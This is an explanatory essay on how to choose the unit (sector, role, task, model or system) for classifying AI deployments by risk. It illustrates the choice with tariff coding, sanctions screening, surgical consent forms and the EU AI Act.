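# Choosing the unit of risk classification for AI deployments: sector, role, task, model or system

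## What it means to classify an AI deployment by risk

Risk classification means sorting uses of artificial intelligence into classes, such as minimal, limited and high, so that the uses able to do the most harm get the most scrutiny. Governments do it in legislation, and companies and hospitals do it in their own policies. They want to classify deployments, meaning particular AI systems that particular organisations put to particular uses. But to write a workable rule, they have to attach the class to some feature of the deployment, which might be the sector, the job role, the single task, the underlying model or the whole system in its setting. The same product can fall into different classes depending on which of these units of classification they choose.

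### What a risk class does

A risk class matters because of the duties that come with it. Before anyone uses a high-risk system, its supplier may have to test it, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal demonstration that the system meets the legal requirements. Once the system is running, people may also have to review its outputs, collect evidence about its performance and report serious incidents. A low-risk system may carry almost no duties. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guidance page from the German regulator, lists email spam filters, personalised product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games among the uses that face minimal rules or none.

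Duties can also vary in strength within a class. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a scholarly article on the European Union's AI law, proposes criteria for scaling requirements for data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. But someone usually assigns the class early, on limited information, and that class then determines whether a detailed assessment ever happens. A hospital might let a department head approve a tool classed as low-risk in an afternoon and send one classed as high-risk to a committee for three months.

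### Severity and likelihood

Risk is usually defined as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the definitions in the EU AI Act, defines it this way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two factors when it refers to institutions acting in proportion to the severity and likelihood of AI risks. On severity, *Article 3* lists the outcomes that make an incident "serious", including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

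An example helps here. Suppose that a hospital's outpatient clinic buys an office assistant. A software vendor built it on a general-purpose language model and connected it to the clinic's email, appointment calendar and patient records. The clinic's secretaries use it to book visits, complete insurance forms, order supplies and forward laboratory results to physicians. For any one of these jobs, a simple way to combine the two parts of risk is to multiply:

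expected harm = P(error) × P(nobody catches the error) × severity of an uncaught error

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the assistant gets one booking in 50 wrong, nobody notices, and the patient makes a wasted trip. If a wasted trip counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.02 units per booking. The assistant also sends one laboratory result in 1,000 to the wrong physician, and a nurse who reconciles the results misses one in 20 of those mistakes, which leaves one uncaught mistake per 20,000 results. If an uncaught mistake does, on average, 10,000 times the harm of a wasted trip, the expected harm is 0.5 units per result. That is 25 times the expected harm of a booking, even though the uncaught mistakes are 400 times rarer than booking errors. Without the nurse, the expected harm would rise to 10 units per result.

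People who classify real deployments seldom have such numbers. The legal definition describes risk as a combination without specifying how to calculate it, so somebody has to judge how many wasted trips equal one late diagnosis. The formula is still useful because its terms depend on different things. The error rate depends heavily on the model, the catch rate on the clinic's procedures, and the severity on the task and the decision that the output informs. Each unit of classification captures only some of these terms well.

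### Five units, one office assistant

A sector use is a field of activity together with the purpose that AI serves in it. Classifying the clinic's assistant by sector use depends heavily on how broadly the rule describes the field. "Health care" groups the assistant with diagnostic software, while "office administration" groups it with a tool for a law firm's correspondence. Under the EU AI Act, the relevant purpose is the *intended purpose*, the use that the provider (roughly, the supplier) specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

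Classifying by role means asking whose work the assistant shares or takes over. A role is an occupation or job made up of many tasks, usually with duties that someone answers for. In the clinic, the role is medical secretary, so the risk class would reflect what hospitals trust secretaries to do and how closely they supervise them. If the clinic gave the same software to its nurses, the class might go up.

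A task is one piece of work with a definable output, such as a booked appointment or a completed claim form. Classifying by task means considering what happens if that output is wrong. The assistant then has a risk class for each task instead of one overall, perhaps low for ordering printer paper and much higher for forwarding laboratory results.

Model capability is what a model can do across all uses, whoever deploys it. A classifier who starts here asks, for instance, whether the model could help somebody break into a computer network. The answer is the same for the clinic as for every other customer. Lawmakers can combine this unit with others. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

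The system in its setting is the model together with its tools, data, users and checks, and the decisions its output feeds into. Classifying this unit requires knowing what the assistant can access and what happens to its output, such as whether it can send a letter or only draft one, and whether anyone reads the draft. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) give a reason for using this unit, drawn from earlier work on evaluating AI. A capability may point to a hazard, but whether harm follows depends on the people using the system, the context and the wider systems around it. They also distinguish automation, where an AI agent does the task without the worker, from augmentation, where it supports the worker. In the scenarios they generated, automation was mainly associated with operational failures and financial losses, and augmentation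 with harm to the workers themselves, such as fading skills. Because a language model wrote the scenarios, they are evidence of what could go wrong but provide little evidence of how often it does.

The differences between the units are clearest when a deployment changes. The table lists five changes and, for each unit, whether the classifier would have something new to classify.

| Change | Sector use | Role | Task | Model capability | System in its setting |
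|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor sells the same assistant to a freight forwarder for shipping documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The hospital's billing clerks start using it for the claim forms that secretaries already complete with it | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Secretaries start using it to transcribe dictated letters as well | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The vendor swaps in a more capable model | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
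| The clinic lets it send letters that a secretary used to read first | No | No | No | No | Yes |

An assessor who classifies the whole system would notice all five changes but would have to reassess it after each one. If the assessor classified the model instead, they would notice only one of the changes but could do the work once for every customer.

### Two ways to get the class wrong

Under-classification means giving a deployment a lower risk class than its possible harm warrants. If the hospital classifies the assistant as office software and requires no checks, nobody may be watching when it sends a laboratory result to the wrong physician. Over-classification means giving a deployment a higher class than its possible harm warrants. If the hospital treats everything the assistant does as high-risk because it happens in a hospital, a reviewer has to approve even orders for printer paper.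 That costs money and takes attention away from the laboratory results, and the hospital may give up on a tool that would have helped its patients. Giving one class to a product that performs tasks of different risk can produce both errors at once. A "medium" class for the whole assistant may be too strict for ordering paper and too lax for sending laboratory results.

Both definitions assume that a deployment has a correct class, which nobody observes directly. A record without incidents is weaker evidence of that class than it looks. On the invented figures above, a clinic that handles 5,000 results a year would lose one about every four years, so its managers could learn very little from three years without a loss.

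### How O\*NET describes work

Studying AI risk by role or task requires a list of roles and tasks. Many researchers use the lists in O\*NET, the US government database that describes occupations by the work people do in them. Its staff update it several times a year, and it holds data from workers and occupational experts on 912 occupations, according to the release notes in O\*NET's *What's New?*.

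O\*NET divides occupations into tasks. Its *Task Statements* file lists 18,838, each belonging to exactly one occupation. A task is "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and at least 3.0 on average importance; the rest are "supplemental". To compare work across occupations, O\*NET adds detailed work activities, which are generic descriptions shared by several tasks and so, despite the name, broader than a task. The *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* file lists 2,087 of these, each under one intermediate activity, which is itself under one general activity. The *Tasks to DWAs* file contains 24,087 links, an average of eleven or twelve tasks per detailed activity.

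The clinic's secretaries have an entry of their own, O\*NET OnLine's *Medical Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, which gives "Clinic Office Assistant" as one of the job titles. It has 15 tasks, 11 core and four supplemental. One line of it runs through the layers like this:

- Occupation: Medical Secretaries and Administrative Assistants
- Task: Complete insurance or other claim forms
- Detailed work activity: Prepare documentation for contracts, transactions, or regulatory compliance
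- Intermediate activity: Prepare documentation for contracts, applications, or permits
- General activity: Documenting/Recording Information

O\*NET is designed to describe jobs, and its scores are a poor guide to harm. Its importance score measures how much a task matters to the job. On a scale of 0 to 100, greeting visitors scores 87, the same as routing messages such as laboratory results. Transcribing practitioners' diagnoses into patients' records scores 90 but is only a supplemental task, which under O\*NET's criteria must mean that it falls short on relevance.

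The database has a question about severity, but it covers the whole job. The survey behind the entry asked how serious the result would usually be if the worker made a mistake that was not easily correctable. Of those who answered, 47% chose "not serious at all", 18% "fairly serious" and 25% "serious". Some may have been thinking of supply orders and others of diagnoses, and we can't tell which from the figures.

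Grouping tasks by detailed work activity makes them easier to compare but loses more of the context. Singulariki's *Prepare documentation for contracts, transactions, or regulatory compliance*, a third-party page that draws on O\*NET data, lists 37 tasks from 28 occupations under that activity. They include the medical secretary's claim forms, a stock clerk's order receipts and a freight forwarder's paperwork for customs clearance. These tasks involve similar actions, but what depends on each document differs greatly.

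Researchers who want a severity rating for each task have to add it themselves. La Malfa and colleagues did so for 2,078 computer-based tasks from 209 roles. They had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write up to five risk scenarios for each task, and the resulting 8,356 scenarios carry severity labels from minimal to critical. Forty-five workers then judged 450 scenarios from their own roles and gave them an average plausibility rating of 4.03 out of 5. These ratings are decent evidence that such scenarios could happen, but they don't measure likelihood, which is the other component of risk besides severity.

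### Why general-purpose models made the choice harder

The choice of unit mattered less with older software. A program that scheduled appointments could do only that task, and it served people in one or two roles. Anyone classifying it by task, stated purpose or capabilities would have been assessing much the same thing.

A general-purpose model breaks that link. The European Commission's published text of the Act defines it as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many different systems. The model behind the clinic's assistant could also assign tariff codes for an importer, screen names against sanctions lists for a bank and draft consent forms for a surgeon. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by levels of risk, and the Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the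 European Parliament briefing.

Users now also help decide what the product does. A vendor states a purpose when it sells the assistant, but a secretary decides what to type into it, and the software may not stop her from asking it to summarise a patient's symptoms. The Act uses the term *reasonably foreseeable misuse* for use outside the intended purpose that results from human behaviour a provider could expect.

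Good performance on one task also doesn't reliably carry over to another. Bengio and colleagues described the leading systems of February 2026 as "jagged" because they could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled with some apparently simpler tasks, such as recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. A clinic whose assistant has written good letters for a year may still know little about how the assistant will handle a laboratory result.

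## Three routine tasks and the harm a mistake can do

Importers assign a customs code to every product they bring into a country. Banks compare their customers' names with lists of people they may not serve, and hospitals give patients a consent form to sign before an operation. This is mostly desk work, but a wrong code can lead to a penalty of several times the unpaid duty, a missed name can lead to payments to a drug trafficker, and a faulty form can lead to an operation that the patient would have refused.

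### Assigning tariff codes

Tariff codes come from the Harmonized System, a catalogue of traded goods that the World Customs Organization maintains and more than 200 customs administrations use. The first two digits identify a chapter, the first four a heading and the first six a subheading. These six digits are the same everywhere, and countries then add their own. Goods entering the United States need ten digits in all.

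A small detail can move a product to another code. Wang, Tan and Chen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification*, give the example of a plug-in hybrid SUV with a 2.5-litre petrol engine. Somebody who notices just the engine might choose 8703.23, which covers vehicles with only a spark-ignition engine, and somebody who also notices the electric motor might choose 8703.40, which covers hybrids that can't be plugged in. The right subheading is 8703.60, because this car can be plugged in.

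To find a code, a customs broker (an agent who files import paperwork for others) first collects facts about the product, such as its material, form and function. The broker then picks the headings that might fit and reads their legal notes, since a note may exclude the product or send it to another chapter. If several headings still fit, the broker turns to the General Interpretive Rules. Under rule 3(a), a heading that names the product specifically takes precedence over a more general one. Under rule 3(b), a product made of several components is classified by the component that gives it its "essential character". Rule 6 applies the same reasoning to subheadings. The broker then adds the national digits and files the declaration.

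A choice that looks sensible can easily break these rules. In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) discuss 3D-printer filament made of polylactic acid, a plastic. Chapter 39 puts any plastic strand thicker than one millimetre under heading 3916. Subheading 3907.70 looks right because it names polylactic acid, but it covers the plastic in primary forms such as granules. Their own system misclassified the filament. They report that language models asked to do the whole task in one step typically get one aspect right, most often the material, and then write a fluent justification that cites rules but overlooks the other aspects. A busy reviewer may find such a justification harder to question than a bare code.

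The code determines the import duty and, in many countries, the value-added tax. Officials also use it to find goods that may face anti-dumping duties (extra charges on imports sold at unfairly low prices), export controls or permit requirements. One product in Zhang and colleagues' test data is a highly concentrated anaesthetic cream for tattooing. The published answer key classified it as a cosmetic, but their audit favoured classifying it as a medicine. If customs officers use the code to decide which shipments to refer to a medicines regulator, a cream classified as a cosmetic could reach customers without the regulator checking it.

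Nobody at the port is likely to notice. Customs officials around the world process more than a billion declarations a year and can't examine most of them closely. Software can reject a code that doesn't exist, but it accepts a wrong code that is in the official schedule. The importer pays too little duty, and its database supplies the same code for the next shipment. An audit may find the mistake years later, after hundreds of entries. Meanwhile, competitors who pay the full duty lose sales. If the wrong code carries a higher duty, the importer overpays and may never find out.

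#### What a wrong code can cost

Section 1592 of Title 19 of the U.S. Code caps the penalties for a materially false customs declaration according to how much the importer was at fault. Suppose an importer brings in goods with a dutiable value of $1 million and a domestic value of $1.4 million. It declares them under a code with a 2.5% duty, when the right code carries 25%. It pays $25,000 instead of $250,000, so the government loses $225,000.

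| Degree of fault | Cap on the penalty | Cap in this example | Cap if the importer reports the mistake first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Twice the lost duty, or the domestic value if lower | $450,000 | Interest on the lost duty |
| Gross negligence | Four times the lost duty, or the domestic value if lower | $900,000 | Interest on the lost duty |
| Fraud | The domestic value | $1,400,000 | $225,000 |

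The importer also has to pay the missing $225,000 in every case. To get the lower caps in the last column, it must come forward before it knows of a formal investigation. Even a false code that leaves the duty unchanged can bring a negligence penalty of up to 20% of the dutiable value, or $200,000 here. If the case goes to court, the government only has to prove that the false declaration happened, and the importer then has to show that it wasn't negligent.

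The statute exempts clerical errors and mistakes of fact unless they form part of a pattern of negligent conduct. An electronic system that unintentionally repeats an initial clerical error doesn't by itself create such a pattern. These rules probably wouldn't protect an importer whose AI system picks the wrong heading. Choosing between headings means interpreting legal text, so a bad choice looks more like a mistake of law than a clerical error. Kholofelo Kugler, head of trade law at the software company Besso, warns in the World Trade Institute's *From Firefighting to Foresight* (2026) that automation without a sound legal basis "does not reduce errors — it scales them". Her company sells an alternative, but the concern is reasonable for any system that reuses its own answers.

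Ford's 2024 settlement shows the sums involved. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* alleges that Ford imported Transit Connect cargo vans from Turkey with temporary rear seats, declared them as passenger vehicles, and removed the seats after customs clearance. The duty was 2.5% on passenger vehicles and 25% on cargo vans, or $500 instead of $5,000 on a $20,000 van, and Ford imported hundreds of thousands of vans.

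A federal appeals court had ruled five years earlier that customs officials were right to treat the vehicles as cargo vans, according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024). The settlement also covered allegations that Ford had understated the value of some vehicles. It included no finding of liability, and a spokesperson quoted in The Financial Express' *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024) said that Ford strongly disagreed with much of the government's account. Because the government alleged a deliberate scheme, the case does not show how often importers choose the wrong code by accident, or what they pay when they do. But an innocent mistake about the same vans would have cost the US Treasury just as much duty.

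#### How accurately AI assigns codes

The answer depends heavily on the test. Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, built one from rulings in which US customs officials told importers the correct code for a product. On 200 rulings set aside for testing, OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking got all ten digits right 25% of the time and the first six 55.5% of the time. An open model from Meta that they had trained on about 18,000 other rulings scored 40% and 57.5%. Both authors work for Flexify.AI, a tariff-software company. Importers tend to ask for rulings when a product is hard to classify, so ordinary goods may be easier.

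*HSCODECOMP* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 AI systems on assigning tariff codes to 632 ordinary products from an online marketplace, using the cluttered titles that sellers write. A panel of 26 specialists assigned the reference codes. The best system, an agent running on GPT-5 that could search the web and the tariff rules, got the chapter right for 82% of products, the heading for 72%, the subheading for 62% and all ten digits for 46.8%. Human experts scored 95% at ten digits. An importer that filed the agent's answers without review would have misdeclared about half of these products.

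Simple ways of catching the mistakes didn't work. Lan and colleagues ran a text-only version of the agent up to 16 times per product and took the most common answer, which hardly changed the accuracy. When they had the agent review and revise its own reasoning, accuracy went from 42.7% to 42.6%. So a company that has the same model double-check its codes may gain very little protection.

Zhang and colleagues ran a newer model on the same products in 2026 and took it through a fixed sequence of steps. It matched 64.2% of the codes at six digits, only slightly more than the GPT-5 agent had. But they dispute the answer key. A second language model and then a reviewer with customs training went through the 226 products on which the system and the key disagreed. They found the system's code better supported for 96 products and the key's for 34, judged 83 to be borderline cases on which professionals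 could reasonably differ, and blamed faulty data for the other 13. If the 96 and the 13 count as correct, accuracy rises to 81.5%, or 515 of 632. (Zhang and colleagues give 85.8%, which doesn't follow from the counts they publish.)

They were auditing their own system, and they call the result preliminary. Lan and colleagues had also asked a senior expert to recode a tenth of their products, who disagreed with the answer key on only 2% of them. But if Zhang and colleagues' reviewer is right about the 83 borderline products, 13% of the benchmark has no single code that every professional would accept.

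The highest score comes from a vendor, Harmonize.ai, which reports in *How We Measured 96.5% 10-digit HTS Accuracy* that in January 2026 its tool got all ten digits right for 193 of the 200 ATLAS test items. The tool searches 73,962 US customs rulings, and the test items also come from such rulings, so it may sometimes have found the ruling that contained the answer. The company describes controls against inflated results, and good brokers look up old rulings too. The score is therefore better evidence of accuracy on goods that customs officials have already ruled on than on new ones. Most of the models in the older tests date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

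### Screening names against sanctions lists

A sanctions list names people and organisations that a government forbids dealings with. The main US list comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury Department. A bank checks customers against the list when they open an account and again when the list changes. It also checks the parties to many payments as the payments go through. Software raises an alert if a name is similar enough to one on the list. An analyst then looks at details such as the address or date of birth and either clears the alert or blocks the account.

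The comparison has to be approximate, or "fuzzy", because people spell and abbreviate names in different ways. One common method counts the edits, meaning the characters that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other:

similarity = 100 × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer name)

"SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." are two ways of writing the name of a Slovenian company. The longer version has ten characters, including the space. If the software treats capital and small letters as different, converting one name to the other takes six edits, and the similarity is 40. If it ignores capitals, only the three full stops differ, and the similarity is 70. If it also strips punctuation, the names are identical and score 100.

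The bank must choose the score at which the software raises an alert. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff study, treat thresholds from 80 to 95 as realistic, so a score of 70 would not raise an alert. A lower threshold catches more listed parties but also flags more innocent ones. The table uses invented numbers for a bank with 100,000 customers, ten of whom are on the list, and assumes an analyst needs ten minutes per alert.

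| Threshold | Listed customers caught | Listed customers missed | Other customers flagged | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9 | 1 | 2,000 | 335 hours |
| 90 | 7 | 3 | 300 | 51 hours |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 9 hours |

At a threshold of 80, about one alert in 223 is real, and analysts who clear false alarms all day may start to clear alerts too quickly. Raising the threshold to 95 saves 326 hours but lets four more listed customers through. Analysts review false alarms, but a missed match produces no alert, so nobody has anything to review.

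#### Missed matches

Civil liability under US sanctions is strict, so OFAC can penalise a company that did not know it was dealing with a listed party. The Slovenian company in the example above was a real one that sold software through Apple's App Store. OFAC listed it as a significant foreign narcotics trafficker on 24 February 2015. Apple screened its developers the same day but missed it. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) gives Apple's explanation that its tool had failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list.

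Apple had other chances to catch the mistake. The address it had for SIS matched the one on OFAC's list. OFAC had also listed the company's majority owner, whose full name Apple had on file as an account administrator, but Apple screened only the people it had recorded as developers. SIS then transferred its apps to two other companies, and Apple did no further screening. Apple made 47 payments connected with the blocked apps and took about two years to notice the match. Even then, it kept paying one of the other companies for several months.

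Apple paid $466,912 to settle, about 0.6% of the statutory maximum of $74.3 million. It had reported the matter itself, and OFAC judged the case "non-egregious" but found that Apple had shown reckless disregard for the sanctions rules.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that Starling Bank's automated system had compared customers with only a fraction of the full sanctions list since 2017. A better matching model wouldn't have helped with the missing names, because the system never compared customers with them. According to the FCA, Starling became aware of the problem in January 2023, by which time it had grown from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) sets the fine at £28,959,426, reduced from £40,959,426 because the bank settled. The case also covered more than 54,000 accounts that the bank had opened for high-risk customers despite agreeing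 not to, so we can't tell how much of the fine was for the screening.

#### People wrongly flagged

The US Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) deals with the opposite mistake. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, sold an add-on that warned lenders and shops if a customer's name matched one on OFAC's list. The add-on compared only first and last names. In 2011 a dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report had flagged him as a potential match. His wife bought the car instead.

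Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried such an alert. The Court allowed claims for damages over the inaccurate alerts only from the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses. It held that the other 6,332, whose misleading alerts had stayed in the company's files, had not suffered an injury concrete enough to sue over. The software had made the same kind of mistake about everyone in the group, but whether they could claim damages for it depended on whether a business had received their report.

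#### How well language models screen

Allen and Hatfield tested whether language models could reduce both kinds of mistake. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four alternatives: an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a variant that should match and a near miss that shouldn't. GPT-4o wrote the variants and near misses. Four large language models then scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100. Across the realistic thresholds, the models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found about 11% more of the true matches. Smaller models from the same companies did nearly as well, with 80% fewer false positives.

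If the 92% reduction carried over to the bank in the table, the 2,000 false alarms at a threshold of 80 would fall to 160, but the test differed from a bank's work. Half of its pairs were true matches, while a bank may see one listed customer in 10,000. Allen and Hatfield also left out the names of individuals because the lists contain so many phonetic spellings, and they used organisations from ten countries whose main languages share the Roman alphabet. The names on OFAC's list most often come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The results are therefore good evidence about company names such as SIS, but weak evidence about a person whose name has six possible spellings in English.

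The models' scores also clustered near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold made little difference. This makes the system easier to run, but a bank couldn't recover many missed matches by lowering the threshold, as it could with fuzzy matching.

The large models were also slow. They took 0.45 seconds per comparison, so checking one name against 10,000 entries in sequence would take 75 minutes. Allen and Hatfield used fuzzy matching to settle the clear cases and sent only those scoring between 45 and 98 to a language model, which cut the running time by 45% without losing accuracy. *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), by the sanctions data supplier OpenSanctions, suggests that language models have a different advantage because they can use context, much as friends work out which Stephen somebody means from the school he went to. A system that works this way would need more than each customer's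 name.

### Drafting consent forms

Before an operation, somebody prepares a document that describes the procedure, its benefits and risks, and the alternatives. Often it is a standard form with blanks for the surgeon to fill in. The surgeon discusses it with the patient, who signs. The signature is evidence of consent, but the consent is valid only if the patient is capable of making the decision, makes it freely and has enough information.

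In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

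Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which created a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, partly because a grave injury to the baby was very unlikely. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court awarded £5.25 million in damages. Like that court, some US states base the duty to disclose on what a patient would want to know, while others base it on what a competent physician would normally disclose.

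Research has stricter formal requirements. US federal rules require researchers to describe any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts, disclose appropriate alternatives and make clear that participation is voluntary. The consent form must open with a concise summary of the key information. For most studies, an ethics committee must approve the form before anyone signs it.

Patients will find it hard to notice an omission. They can spot a misspelled name or ask about a sentence they don't understand, but a form that lists nine of an operation's ten serious risks looks as complete to them as one that lists all ten, because they are reading it to learn what the risks are. The surgeon could notice, but may have signed the same template 200 times and no longer read it closely.

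Ethics committees can also miss problems in consent forms. Between 2005 and 2009, researchers in the SUPPORT trial randomly assigned about 1,300 extremely premature infants at more than 20 US hospitals to higher or lower oxygen levels. Ethics committees approved the consent forms, but in 2013 the federal Office for Human Research Protections concluded that the forms had failed to describe the reasonably foreseeable risks of blindness, neurological damage and death. Leaders of the National Institutes of Health, which had funded the trial, publicly defended it. Experts can disagree about whether a form leaves out a risk, so it is hard to say how often forms are wrong.

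#### Rewording a form and choosing its contents

"Drafting a consent form" can mean rewording a finished form so that more people can read it, or the quite different job of deciding which risks to include.

Suppose a hospital's form for thyroid surgery mentions a one-in-100 chance of permanent damage to a nerve that controls the voice. An assistant that rewords the form might turn this into "your voice may be hoarse for a while". That is a serious mistake, but a reviewer who compares the two versions line by line has a good chance of finding it. If the assistant writes the form from scratch and leaves the nerve out, the reviewer has no original to compare it with and has to remember the risk unprompted. And under the *Montgomery* test, a good list of risks depends partly on the patient. A small risk to the voice may matter far more to a singer than to somebody who works alone, and an assistant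 that knows only the name of the operation can't take that into account.

Ali, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Literacy Gap for Surgical Consents*, used GPT-4 to simplify consent forms from 15 academic medical centres. The average reading level fell from first-year college to eighth grade, and reviewers, including a malpractice defence lawyer, found that the simplified forms were still medically and legally sufficient. They then had GPT-4 write new forms for five operations. All five received perfect scores on a standard rubric, and specialist surgeons accepted them.

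This is encouraging evidence for rewording, but five forms is a very small sample for judging how well GPT-4 writes new ones. If GPT-4 made a serious omission in 45% of its forms, it would still have a 5% chance of writing five good ones in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The result is evidence against a failure rate higher than that, but it can't distinguish a rate of one in ten from one in 10,000.

Decker, Trang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model-Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures*, compared one chatbot's consent text for six common operations with versions written by five surgeons. The chatbot scored higher overall for completeness and accuracy, 2.2 against 1.6, and did much better on benefits and alternatives, but both averaged 1.7 on risks. The surgeons' versions did not set a high standard, so anyone who objects to AI drafting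 has to compare it with the forms hospitals really use. But the chatbot had no advantage on risks, where omissions are hardest for the patient to notice.

For research consent forms, Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, had an open model from the French company Mistral write the key-information section for four clinical trials. Eight evaluators found it about as accurate and complete as the human-written versions, and easier to understand (91% against 67%). The model worked from the trial protocols, where the researchers had already written down the material it needed, so the job was closer to rewording than it first appears. All three studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may well choose risks better. But experts judged the text in each study, and a form that satisfies experts may still leave out something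 that mattered to a particular patient.

### Most mistakes do little damage

These tasks are not always dangerous. Many neighbouring tariff codes carry the same duty, so confusing them may affect only trade statistics. Importers can ask customs officials for a ruling in advance, and an importer that finds its own negligent mistake and reports it in time owes the duty plus interest. If about one product in eight really is borderline, a competent broker could defend many of the choices counted as errors.

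In sanctions screening, most customers' names don't resemble any on the list. An analyst can usually clear a false alarm in a few minutes, and the customer may never hear of it. Even Apple, which paid a listed company and its successors for two years, settled for a sum that was trivial for a business of its size.

If a consent form omits a risk, the surgeon can still mention it in the conversation that should accompany the form. Most omitted risks also never materialise. If an omitted complication affects one patient in 1,000, the other 999 suffer no physical injury from the omission. They do lose the chance to weigh that risk, which many ethicists would count as a harm in itself, but courts seldom award damages for that alone. Families in the SUPPORT trial who sued lost because they couldn't prove that taking part had injured their children.

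This is a strong argument against treating every tariff code or consent form as an emergency, but a weaker one for treating the tasks as harmless, because how much anyone can correct depends on when they notice the mistake. Customs officials can collect missing duty years later. A bank can release a payment it blocked by mistake, but it will probably not recover one it sent to a trafficker. A surgeon can add a missing risk to the consent form on the morning of the operation, but can't correct the omission once the operation is over.

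### The same task with different stakes

On 23 February 2015, SIS was an ordinary app developer, and a screening tool that couldn't match its name would have done no harm. OFAC listed SIS the next day, which made every later payment to it a potential violation, even though Apple's records, its software and the task hadn't changed.

The harm from a wrong tariff code can also vary. A government can raise the duty on one code overnight, or impose an anti-dumping duty on goods that importers usually declare under it, and a mistake that used to cost nothing becomes expensive. The person assigning the code may not know about the change. A hospital can use the same assistant to draft consent forms for the removal of a mole and for the first human trial of a drug. In each case somebody enters a few facts and gets back a code, a score or a page of text. How much harm a mistake can do depends on what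 other people then do with the result, which task descriptions like "assign tariff codes", "screen names" and "draft consent forms" don't specify.

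## The case for classifying by sector and intended use

A model that ranks films does little harm when it puts a good film in tenth place. If an employer uses the same model to rank job applicants, the person in tenth place may miss an interview and never learn why. The software and its error rate are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the software would treat them alike. Classifying by sector and intended use can separate them before anyone has measured an error rate.

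The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that classifies AI systems by sector and intended use. It lists the uses that lawmakers considered most dangerous to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. A system's class depends mainly on whether its provider intends it for one of those uses.

### Why start from the use

Sector and purpose are good guides to severity because they describe the decision that the output will inform. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mostly give reasons of this kind. When police use AI, the result can be surveillance, arrest or detention, and the person affected has little power to resist. A credit score often determines whether someone can get housing, electricity or a phone contract.

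The severity of harm also changes more slowly than the technology. A vendor may replace the model behind a benefits tool three times in a year, and the error rate may change each time, but wrongly losing benefits does a family just as much harm. A classification based on use therefore doesn't go out of date whenever a better model comes out.

Legislators and voters can also debate a list of uses. People can hold a view on whether software should help to examine asylum applications without knowing what a false positive rate is. The EU's list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. It includes credit scoring for mortgages, but the European Commission leaves out scoring for travel loans and for borrowing to trade securities, because it doesn't consider those services essential. Anyone who thinks car insurance belongs on the list can point to the line that should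 change. Debating a threshold on a technical benchmark would be much harder.

Companies can also use the list to plan. It is the same in every member state, and providers must check it before they sell a system, so a start-up can find out whether its idea is high-risk before writing any code. The law firm Gowling WLG (2026) advises most businesses to use even the draft guidelines as a roadmap for development.

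The approach works best when it singles out particular uses within a sector rather than treating the whole sector as dangerous. In health care, the Act classifies software that ranks emergency calls by urgency as high-risk, along with chatbots that judge how urgently people in a mental health crisis need help. The entry covering these uses doesn't include software that schedules medical appointments or estimates healing times so that a hospital can plan its beds. A rule covering all of health care would have put a clinic's appointment-booking assistant in the same class as the crisis chatbot.

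A coarse class is also easier to defend if it only determines which systems get a closer look. From December 2027, certain organisations will have to assess how their use of listed systems may affect people's rights before they start using them, according to the European Commission's November 2026 notice, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The list selects the systems, and the assessment can then deal with the details of each setting.

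### How the EU AI Act assigns the class

The Act is law, but the Commission's guidelines on applying it are still unsettled. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by the start of December.

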